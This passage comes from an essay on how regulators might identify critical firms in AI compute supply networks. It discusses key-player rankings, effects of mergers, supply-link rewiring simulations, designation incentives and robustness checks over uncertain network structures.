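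Mergers change the ranking even when every link is recorded correctly. In the eleven-player network at a = 0.2, a merger between any two players would make the merged firm the key player, if the two behaved as before. Even players 3 and 4, who are among the least important individually, would outrank player 1 if they merged, because removing both causes a loss of 42.2, compared with 41.7 for player 1. Denbee and colleagues counted Lloyds TSB and Halifax Bank of Scotland as two banks, although they had the same owner for part of the period. A regulator could reasonably count such firms as one or two, but should check whether that choice changes its targets.

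### How firms adapt

If firms quickly replace a lost partner, removing or restricting that partner achieves less than it would if the network were fixed. The Swedish offenders did not fully replace partners who died. After a death, the monthly number of co-offenders in the surrounding network fell by 24%. Lindquist and colleagues think this is because new criminal partnerships are risky and take time to form. An AI developer can look for a new host openly, and Anthropic signed several within a year, so the effects would probably not last as long in AI.

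Ordinary supply networks change quickly even without intervention. About 55% of supply relationships disappear within a year, according to research that *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* cites. The paper itself simulates whether such changes could make the economy safer. At each step, a computer picks two supply links between the same pair of industries and swaps the suppliers. Firms keep the same amount of each input, and no firm's total sales change by more than 20%. The computer accepts every swap that lowers average systemic risk. If a swap raises risk by Δ, it accepts the swap with probability

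p = exp(−βΔ)

When β is zero, the computer accepts every swap. A higher β makes it more selective, but it still occasionally accepts a swap that makes the arrangement worse. This helps the search escape arrangements that any small change would worsen but a larger change could improve.

In six networks of about a thousand firms each, steering the changes in this way reduced average risk by 16% to 50%. Accepting every swap left risk within about 10% of its original level, so a regulator that only encourages firms to change suppliers should not expect the system to become safer. There was least room to reduce risk in a Hungarian food network where two firms accounted for most of it. AI may have the same problem, since swapping chip designers would not help if they all used TSMC.

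These simulations leave out the cost of switching and treat firms in the same industry as interchangeable. Firms also have little reason to make the best changes themselves. Jackson and colleagues describe a network as pairwise stable if nobody gains by ending a relationship and no two parties both gain by starting one. The relationships in such a network can still be bad for everyone else, because a developer that chooses the cheapest host does not bear the extra risk to that host's other customers.

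A rule can push firms towards a worse arrangement. Suppose X and Y train at cloud A, Z trains at cloud B, and each cloud has room for two runs. The regulator designates only A, because its sudden failure would stop two runs, and A raises its prices to cover the cost of complying. If Y then moves to B, a failure at B would stop two runs instead of one, and the regulator doesn't oversee B. Designating A and B as a pair would remove this reason to move.

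Firms might also arrange their business to avoid designation. Suppose A and B each sign an agreement for a third cloud, C, to take over its customers in an emergency. If C has room for two runs, each agreement looks sufficient on its own. But if A and B fail together, three runs need a new host, so at least one has to stop. A regulator should therefore count C's spare capacity only once, however many hosts have reserved it. It should not discourage such agreements, because real backup capacity is better than a designated host that nobody can replace.

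### Checks a regulator can run

Because the true network is uncertain, a regulator can repeat the ranking over many plausible networks and see which firms keep appearing. Suppose it knows that N supplies both clouds, that X and Y can use A, and that Z can use B. It doesn't know whether X or Y could also use B, or whether Z could use A. These three unknown links make eight possible networks. Assume that each cloud has room for everyone who can use it, and apply the dependence test to groups of at most two firms whose removal would stop all three runs:

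| Group | Networks in which the test selects it |
|---|---|
| N | 8 of 8 |
| A and B | 8 of 8 |
| A and Z | 2 of 8 |

The regulator can designate N, A and B without resolving the uncertainty, although the loss from removing A alone varies from 0 to 2 runs. The case for including Z is much weaker, because the test selects A and Z only if neither X nor Y can use B. The regulator could rule out Z by confirming that X can use B.

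A real industry has too many possible networks to list, but a computer can generate a few thousand at random, adding doubtful links less often than well-documented ones. Many links in Cen and colleagues' map would count as doubtful because only one document supports them. This check cannot catch an error that all the generated networks share. For example, if they all leave out a second supplier that could replace N, N will appear at the top every time.

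The regulator should also test different values of a, the strength of encouragement. In the eleven-player network, the best single target is player 2 at a = 0.1 and player 1 at a = 0.2, but players 2 and 7 are the best pair at both values. A regulator that can choose two players therefore doesn't need to know a very precisely. If it can choose only one, player 2 is safer, because it is almost as good a target as player 1 at a = 0.2, while removing player 1 at a = 0.1 achieves only 89% of the best possible reduction.

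It also helps to compare any complicated score with a simple one, such as the number of direct links or the amount of compute. If the two scores would lead the regulator to different firms, it should be able to explain why. For clouds A and B, the explanation would be that customers can switch between them. If the regulator can't explain the difference, the Swedish evidence gives it little reason to prefer the complicated score.

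The most convincing test would use real disruptions, as the Swedish study used deaths. When a data centre fails or a host cancels a contract, the regulator can record how much work stopped, how much moved elsewhere and how long the move took. It should write down its predictions beforehand. For example, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could end at short notice from early 2027. Before then, a regulator could ask Anthropic which hosts would take over the work, and ask those hosts how much spare capacity they have.
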